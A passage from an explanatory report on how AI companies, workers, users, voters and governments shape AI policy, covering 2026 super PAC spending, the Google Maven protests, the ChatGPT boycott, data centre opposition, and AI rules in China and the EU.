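While Congress argued about pre-emption, AI companies and investors tried to influence who would be elected to it, mostly through super PACs. These groups can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

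The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it backs "pro-innovation candidates" who see the need for a national framework. NOTUS calls "national framework" a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own laws.

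The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections (Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). In the spring, however, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC that backed one of the network's candidates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The nonprofit may have used other donors' money, so the transfer doesn't show that it broke Anthropic's condition. But a gift that pays for a group's other work can free up money for campaigns.

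Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's law on frontier models, ran in June's Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite and had $10 million in backing from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them, and then promised to pursue the same AI policies as Bores. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but the district still chose a supporter of AI regulation.

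The table below shows this primary and some of the closer general election races. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI-funded spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission (Leading the Future) and a pro-data-centre group, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
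| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Florida 25th District | Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer; Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
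| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout won the primary but lost the seat |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

These results look bad for Leading the Future and mixed for Public First. But most of the losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats did well nationally, so AI money may not have hurt them. It may have hurt Graham in South Carolina, where her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future seems to have seen the risk, because it spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

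The networks' overall records look far better, but they say little about influence. After the June primaries, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose primaries had taken place had won, according to figures on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. If n candidates each have a probability p₂ of winning without any help, the expected number of winners is

W = n × p₂

If 26 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning (an invented figure), the expected number of wins, W, would be 24.7, so a network could match this record without changing any result. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found this pattern in the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Those PACs won all 74 races in which their candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

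A super PAC can also affect politicians it never targets. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal. Leading the Future wants legislators to know that it will oppose them if they regulate AI without consulting the industry, and Public First that it will support them if they do regulate. The cryptocurrency industry spent heavily in 2024, and the next year Congress passed a stablecoin law that the industry wanted, though President Trump wanted it too. For AI, the signal may have backfired. Bores lost, but legislators could see that his AI policies had not lost the party the seat and that the winner had adopted them.

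These totals don't measure access. A grateful winner in a safe seat may take a donor's calls for years, but a losing candidate can't offer that access. A small sum spent on a certain winner could therefore be a better investment than the $4.8 million spent in South Carolina. Whether such access changes any law won't be clear until the new Congress votes on pre-emption and audits. Companies are also spending at state level, where most of the rules are. The Daily Signal's *The New Kingmakers* reports that Meta alone has given $65 million to four super PACs for state races.

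### Companies that ask for rules

The midterms also make it hard to treat industry as one actor. Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposing sides, so their spending partly cancelled out. By late June, groups that favour safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups that favour lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to a count Rogelberg cites. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. It predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups with something to lose, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies.

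A debate between companies can leave out what neither side wants to discuss. In mid-2026, Leading the Future had $31 million in hand, while Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers that also campaigns for workers' rights, had about $400,000. A candidate who wants to ban automated hiring, for example, might find no group funded by the AI industry willing to help. Keeping an issue out of the debate in this way is a weaker influence than writing the law, and closer to the agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described.

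Large companies may also ask for regulation out of self-interest, because complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. A $5 million audit would take 1% of yearly revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.05% at one that earns $10 billion. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser and himself a technology investor, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" based on fear. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempts smaller companies. Amodei has the better case on the text of that law, since its main duties start at $500 million in revenue and any effect on competition would therefore favor start-ups.

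Companies can also benefit by asking for rules they already follow. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53, and its rivals only slightly more. Companies can also change their minds as a rule gets closer to adoption. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later, he told another committee that requiring approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. His first request may have been sincere, but it placed no burden on OpenAI because no licensing bill was about to pass.

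A rule that serves a company's interests can also serve the public. If a company already tests its models carefully, it would benefit from a rule requiring its competitors to do the same, and so would everyone else. By Carpenter's standard, capture requires a policy to move away from the public interest. SB 53 dropped the audits and release limits in SB 1047, which could meet that standard, but only if those provisions would have worked, and nobody has tested them.

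Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to advanced AI development, expects the companies' political power to grow along with their products. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) nevertheless classes this power as a reversible obstacle to restraining AI, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. For example, a later legislature can restore an audit requirement that lobbyists removed.

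## Whether workers, users and voters change outcomes

AI companies have the most influence over rules that get little public attention. But sometimes thousands of people object to a single contract or building, forcing a company or an official to respond. Workers, users and voters have all won changes this way since 2018. How long those changes lasted depended largely on who could reverse them.

### Google and Project Maven

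In September 2017 Google signed a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, as part of Project Maven. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal the contract by working through another company, ECS Federal. News of the contract came out in March 2018, and employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to object.

Google employees petitioned the company to cancel a military AI contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". "Google should not be in the business of war", they wrote, in a passage reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. They also warned that the project would hurt Google's "ability to compete for talent". More than 3,000 employees had signed by early April, according to Discover's *Google Decides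 Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*, and more than 4,000 by the start of June, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018).

On 1 June Diane Greene, Google's cloud chief, told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019, as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports. A week later Pichai published AI principles. Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The employees got most of what they asked for, although Google let the contract run for another nine months.

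The concession cost Google little. Executives had played down the contract as worth $9 million, but The Intercept found that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even that was less than a quarter of 1% of the roughly $111 billion its parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2017. Losing a few hundred good engineers could easily have cost more.

The Pentagon continued the project without Google. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that Palantir quickly took over the contract, and that Microsoft, Amazon and a smaller company, Clarifai, also worked on the project. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which has helped the American military carry out strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Taxpayers funded the system's development, but Palantir owns it. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years but had little visible effect on the military's.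 It may also have moved the work to a company less likely to face another protest.

In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Two executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. One of them was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in 2019 that AI researchers "individually have a lot of power" and should vote with their feet.

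In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. About 600 employees signed a letter against the deal in its first days, and roughly 1,000 had signed by early May, according to PixelMind AI's *1,000 Google Workers Sign Letter Against Pentagon AI Deal*, which summarises a press report. Management did not back down. Alphabet had grown from about 85,000 employees in early 2018 to roughly 190,000 by 2026, and the share who signed a protest letter had fallen from about one in twenty to one in two hundred. The Pentagon had also just punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, so giving in to the staff could have harmed Google far more than it did in 2018.

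### The successes that Belfield counted

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) studied campaigns by AI researchers, engineers and their allies between 2013 and 2019, of which the Maven protest was the best known. He gave two reasons for their successes. Officials and executives took researchers seriously because they were experts with a shared culture, and researchers had bargaining power over their employers because they were hard to replace. He cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

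Belfield did not assume that AI workers would keep their power. Few of them belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that kept them from speaking publicly. He wrote that how much power they kept would depend on whether the supply of trained people caught up with demand, and whether a much larger community would stay as united as a small one.

| What Belfield described | What has happened since |
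|---|---|
| Google decided not to renew its Maven contract (2018) | Palantir took over the contract, and in 2026 Google signed its own deal for classified work |
| Google published AI principles (2018) | Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025 |
| Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract (2018) | The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, and Google won a share of its replacement in 2022 |
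| KAIST, a South Korean university, said it would not work on autonomous weapons after 50 researchers threatened a boycott (2018) | No public sign of a reversal |
| A walkout by 20,000 Google workers helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff (2018) | In 2022 Congress let people across the country take sexual harassment claims to court despite such clauses |
| Campaigners got autonomous weapons onto the United Nations' agenda (2013) | In November 2026 governments agreed to start drafting rules |

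Google reversed the changes it had made in its own policies and bids once its view of military work changed. Forced arbitration, which keeps employees' complaints out of court, is harder to bring back because Congress has passed a law on it, though that law resulted mostly from a much wider campaign against sexual harassment. KAIST had little reason to break its promise, because it gave up almost nothing by making it. Two Google employees recognized the problem early. In 2018, while opposing a censored search engine for China, they described fighting one project after another as "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

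### Dismissals, secrecy and the job market

Google was hiring quickly in 2018, but in January 2023 it announced about 12,000 job cuts, and people who fear for their jobs are less likely to sign a letter. Reis also finds signs that workers have resisted military contracts less in recent years. Belfield had warned that engineers would lose bargaining power if companies moved from research towards deploying finished systems. Installing Gemini on a Pentagon network is deployment work that many engineers can do. The few hundred people who can design a frontier model still have bargaining power, but they would have to care enough about a contract to leave over it.

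Companies have also fired workers over protests. Google fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins in April 2024 against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Microsoft fired several employees in 2025 over similar protests.

The dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI is harder to interpret. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him it objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In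 a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a real confidentiality rule while raising a real safety concern. Either way, colleagues who want to tell an evaluator about a problem now have a reason to be careful.

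Secrecy can prevent a protest from starting. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice within days, but only because somebody had leaked the documents. Classified work is harder to expose. Thousands of Google employees could read about Maven on internal mailing lists, but only people with security clearances can see how the Pentagon uses a model on a secret network. They may go to prison for talking about it.

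### The boycott of ChatGPT

Users can stop using a product without anyone's permission. OpenAI announced its own classified contract just after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic ran out, and critics called for a boycott. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower that four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on 28 February 2026 as on the day before. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

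Those figures make the boycott look bigger than it was. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so deletions can quadruple without much effect on the total number of users. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% that Saturday, but some of the fall was probably due to the weekend, since many people use it for work. By Sunday the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Lee also reports a 17% fall in website visits over the week, but the dates given compare a Sunday with a Monday. Worldwide, daily users of the app rose by 3% on 2 March. Claude grew faster, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

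The organisers' own figure is no more reliable as a measure of lost users. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports a claim by the group QuitGPT that more than 2.5 million people had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. OpenAI loses no money when someone shares a post. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* gives estimates of about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers. If all 2.5 million people had been paying subscribers who cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 5% of its subscribers, and the real loss was almost certainly much smaller.

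TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had a billion monthly app users by June, 62% more than a year before. Claude's monthly users grew by 640% over the same year, but Meta AI's grew by 973%. Meta had no part in the dispute, so most of Claude's growth may also have had causes other than the dispute.

The protest had a clearer effect on the contract. The version OpenAI first published barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This wording left out the location and browsing records that agencies can buy from data brokers, one of the gaps Anthropic had worried about. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that after the backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Pentagon to rework the deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the new wording, which bars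 the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly covers "commercially acquired" personal information. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI made this change three days after it reached the deal, and Altman told employees that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He probably would not have reopened the contract that weekend if nobody had complained. The pressure came from lost users and from questions by lawyers, journalists and OpenAI's own staff. He also had leverage, because the Pentagon had just lost one supplier and needed another. The Pentagon could agree easily because it had always denied wanting to spy on Americans. One official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass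 surveillance' in the first place".

How much the wording protects anyone is disputed. It forbids only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and it begins with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers might read as permitting anything the law allows. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's shifting explanations raised more questions than they answered. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so later policy changes would not loosen it, but in the passages it has published, only the directive on autonomous weapons is dated. Outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon applies these terms on a classified network.

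### Autonomous weapons and a statement about Anthropic

Experts have also campaigned from outside the companies. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and wants a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter about such weapons in 2015. Belfield credits AI researchers with helping to persuade arms control groups to take up the issue and the United Nations to start discussing it.

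In 2020 he thought the campaign against autonomous weapons had prospects similar to those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs at the same stage. Those campaigns each won a treaty in about five years, after sympathetic governments gave up on the usual UN forum and negotiated elsewhere without the United States, Russia or China. The talks on autonomous weapons stayed in that forum, which works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to three.

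On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Pentagon is moving faster on the weapons. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone work together, and an internal memo gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for it to begin operating, DefenseScoop reported. Campaigners can take some credit for the talks, but the talks have not yet made any country give up a weapon.

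In a more recent campaign, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement published on 18 November 2026. It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point to the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. According to The Next Web, the signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

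Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. The statement's signatories evidently doubt that this justifies what the company is doing. By early December there was no public sign that the statement had changed Anthropic's plans. Pearl, Pinker and Tegmark are academics, so they can't withhold their labour from the company as Google's engineers could in 2018. They may have more effect on investors, since the statement appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

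### Local opposition to data centres

Residents who oppose data centres have an advantage these experts lack, because developers usually need a local permit to build. Most opponents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and lost countryside more than about AI itself. The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

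The most widely quoted counts of affected projects come from Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company. Its staff compile them from local news, government filings, petitions and social media, as *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* explains. They count a project as blocked if officials refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition, and as delayed if the developer is still trying to build but has fallen behind schedule. Later counts appear in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

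Other trackers count only cancellations and get much smaller numbers. They include the news site Heatmap, cited in Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026); the research firm Sightline, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026); and Relae, cited in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Compiled by | Period | What it counts | Result | Reported by |
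|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | May 2024 to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed | Data Center Watch |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion | TechSpot |
| Heatmap | 2023 to 2025 | Cancelled because of local opposition | 2, then 6, then 25 projects | Uptime Intelligence |
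| Sightline | Up to February 2026 | Cancelled, in its own database | 9 projects | Axios |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped after community opposition | 16 projects, $64 billion | McLaren |

The dollar figures are especially easy to misread. In the first report, one $14 billion project in Arizona made up nearly four-fifths of the value of all blocked projects. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024, then announced a similar project in the same area three months later, after winning the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the two as separate projects. It warns that grid connections, finance and market conditions also delay construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis accepts that some delays and cancellations are real, but criticises reports that take every announced project at face value.

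Gizmodo points out that part of the increase also comes from the building boom, since more proposals mean more refusals. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for data centres of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026, and found that planned capacity was still at historic levels. Opponents have made building slower and less certain, but they have not stopped the boom.

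Still, some of their victories are large and look permanent. In Prince William County, Virginia, two companies wanted to build a complex worth almost $25 billion near a Civil War battlefield. The county approved the rezoning, and residents and a battlefield trust sued. In March 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling that the rezoning was invalid, and the companies gave up, as the University of Florida reports. Voters in Warrenton, also in Virginia, had already removed every council member who supported a data centre for Amazon.

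Voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November 2026 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They passed five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Four Ohio towns, for example, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some of the other votes were only advisory. Places where people had already organised against a data centre were more likely to hold a vote, so the result doesn't show that the same share of all American towns would vote this way.

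New York's governor launched the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres, and a bill for one in Maine failed by a single vote in the state's House. Some places have acted before anyone proposed a project, such as Independence County, Arkansas, which has a moratorium until 2031, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). The briefing finds little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections, but candidates seem to think it might. In Texas, Democrats up and down the ballot campaigned on the issue, and several won, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

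A developer refused permission to build a data centre in one county can try the next, so a ban in one town mostly moves the building elsewhere. If enough places refuse, developers have to build later or farther away, which raises the cost of computing and may slow the training of new models. Blocking construction gives residents no say over what the models do or who may use them. The town's police, schools and employers can still use AI that runs somewhere else.

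### Opinion polls and enacted policy

National opinion is consistent with these local votes. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, while 8% said it is developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In all five surveys that Our World in Data compared, more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

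Federal policy doesn't reflect public opinion. The government's reviews of new models are still officially voluntary, and Congress hasn't passed any of the three bills that would let officials block dangerous ones. Policy came closest to matching opinion when Congress declined to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

On data centres, opinion has turned into policy much more often. In a poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new construction, and many Ohio towns then voted for their own limits. Residents there could vote on a particular project, and the council had the legal power to stop it. A resident who thinks AI is developing too fast can vote for a member of Congress, but has to weigh taxes, health care and everything else in the same vote. The AI industry's midterm spending supported both sides and doesn't explain the gap by itself.

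The polls also give legislators little guidance. One person who thinks AI is moving too fast may worry about losing a job, another about a child's homework, and another about human extinction, and they would want different laws. A member of Congress can learn from a 64% majority that voters are uneasy, but not which laws they would support or whether the issue would change their vote.

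## Whether the answer differs in China and Europe

Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States, which has competitive elections, courts that can overrule a president, and most of the world's frontier developers. China has strong developers, but its courts answer to the Communist Party and its voters can't remove the government. The European Union (EU) has independent courts, elections and a detailed AI law, but very few frontier developers. Chinese companies have somewhat more influence over how AI is used than their weak legal position alone would suggest, and the EU has less than its extensive legal powers would suggest.

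### How China controls its AI companies

In China, rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment for any public AI service that could influence opinion. Its developer must also file details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the service must respect "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a list of acceptable ones, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything about politics. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

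The Carnegie Endowment (2023) treats control of information as the central aim of China's early AI rules, which covered recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. China went further in July 2026 with measures on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI, which Zhao describes in *China's new AI rules*. Some of these leave a lot to developers. For example, ethics reviews rely first on institutions reviewing themselves, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. China still has no comprehensive AI law. The legislature included one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

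Party members also form branches inside private firms, and state funds hold small stakes in some of them. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A 1% stake earns very little, so the fund presumably bought it for the board seat. The public stakes under discussion in the United States, by contrast, might come with no votes.

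A company in China also needs official clearance to send "important data" abroad, and in 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States. Chinese researchers who can't easily travel have less leverage over their employers than American researchers do, though they can still change employers within China.

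### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ant Group, a payments company he had also founded, was about to hold what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators stopped the sale two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). That summer the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the app of Didi, a ride-hailing company, days after Didi listed its shares in New York. Didi left the New York exchange a year later.

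This is government influence at its clearest by the counterfactual test, because Ant's share sale would almost certainly have gone ahead if the government had not intervened. Neither Ant nor Didi could expect a court to protect it, and no American president has stopped a company so quickly at so little legal risk.

The campaign was expensive, however. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, and the companies cut jobs while lockdowns and a property slump were already hurting the economy. In spring 2022 officials began promising to support internet companies again, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping met business leaders including Ma and the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek. The companies had not won a lawsuit or a vote, but the government seems to have relented because it needed growth and wanted to compete with the United States. This suggests that structural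 power, which did not prevent the campaign but probably helped to end it, can work without elections.

### The 2023 rules and the private laboratories

Companies did better with the generative AI rules. The April 2023 draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate and their models' answers were true, which no developer could honestly do. It also gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content, and set its own fines. The final version, published in July, called for "effective measures" to improve accuracy and dropped the deadline and the fines. It also exempted models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, but kept the requirement to respect socialist values.

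It is hard to say how much of this the companies achieved. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced China's earlier rules on algorithms and synthetic media to a long process involving mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies. Something similar probably happened in 2023. But several science and industry ministries, which had their own reasons to want looser rules, also signed the final version. The concessions were on technical and commercial matters, and the political limits stayed in place.

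The state also depends on private laboratories for its best models. The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering". Officials can influence a developer through procurement, computing power and informal instructions, so they rarely need to seize one. But ordering a laboratory to produce a frontier model doesn't ensure that it will succeed. Chinese policy documents promise better pay, easier movement between jobs and access to computing power, which suggests that officials know this. The government had much more power over facial recognition companies, because police could choose among about a thousand suppliers.

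The Cairo Review also finds that American AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, but it finds no evidence that their Chinese competitors are. But an American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military. Outsiders can't easily settle this, since a Chinese laboratory that refused such work probably wouldn't say so publicly. A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could happen in China without anyone abroad hearing of it.

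### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of which involve AI. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The ban would cover AI that writes and alters malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence.

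The exemptions are wide. The commerce ministry explained them to the state news agency (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The table shows how the proposal would treat a model that contains restricted technology.

| How the model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Website, app, programming interface or online software service | Not covered |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Not covered |
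| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Not covered |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence or similar |
| Installed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
| Other installation abroad | Export licence |

The American order of June 2026 did nearly the opposite by stopping foreigners from using two models remotely. China would let foreigners keep using a model on a Chinese company's servers, where the company can still switch it off, but would control the transfer of the technology. An automatic licence would not stop a release, but officials would learn of it in advance, and a later government could make the licence harder to get.

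The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the proposal was not aimed at any country. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, and the public could comment until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). AsiaOne adds that in July officials had reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about a stricter measure, limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

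The October text protects most of what those companies sell abroad, so they may have talked officials out of the stricter version. But Beijing also wants Chinese AI to succeed in foreign markets. In August the internet regulator published a plan for 2026 to 2030 to help digital companies compete internationally, and used it to warn them about bad behaviour abroad, as Trivium China discusses. Because the government and the companies both want Chinese AI to sell abroad, it's impossible to tell from the final text whose wishes mattered.

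### What the EU requires of model developers

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* points out that the EU's AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

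Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It doesn't need approval before a release, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand information, evaluate a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

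A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Thirteen experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 people took part in workshops, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Campaigners claim the largest companies had privileged access. Meta called one draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Meta then refused to sign the finished code, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

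### Company pressure and the delays

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. France, Germany and Italy posed a more serious challenge that November by proposing codes of conduct in place of binding rules for general-purpose models. France had its own developer, Mistral, which lobbied against strict rules with the help of a former French digital minister. Even a small developer can have influence if its government sees it as a national champion. The deal reached in December kept binding rules but put the heaviest duties on the most capable models.

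In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main obligations. The Commission publicly refused. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said she opposed a delay (MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). More than 40 associations warned that even limited changes could weaken people's rights (Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission*). But in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the postponed rules were due to apply (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

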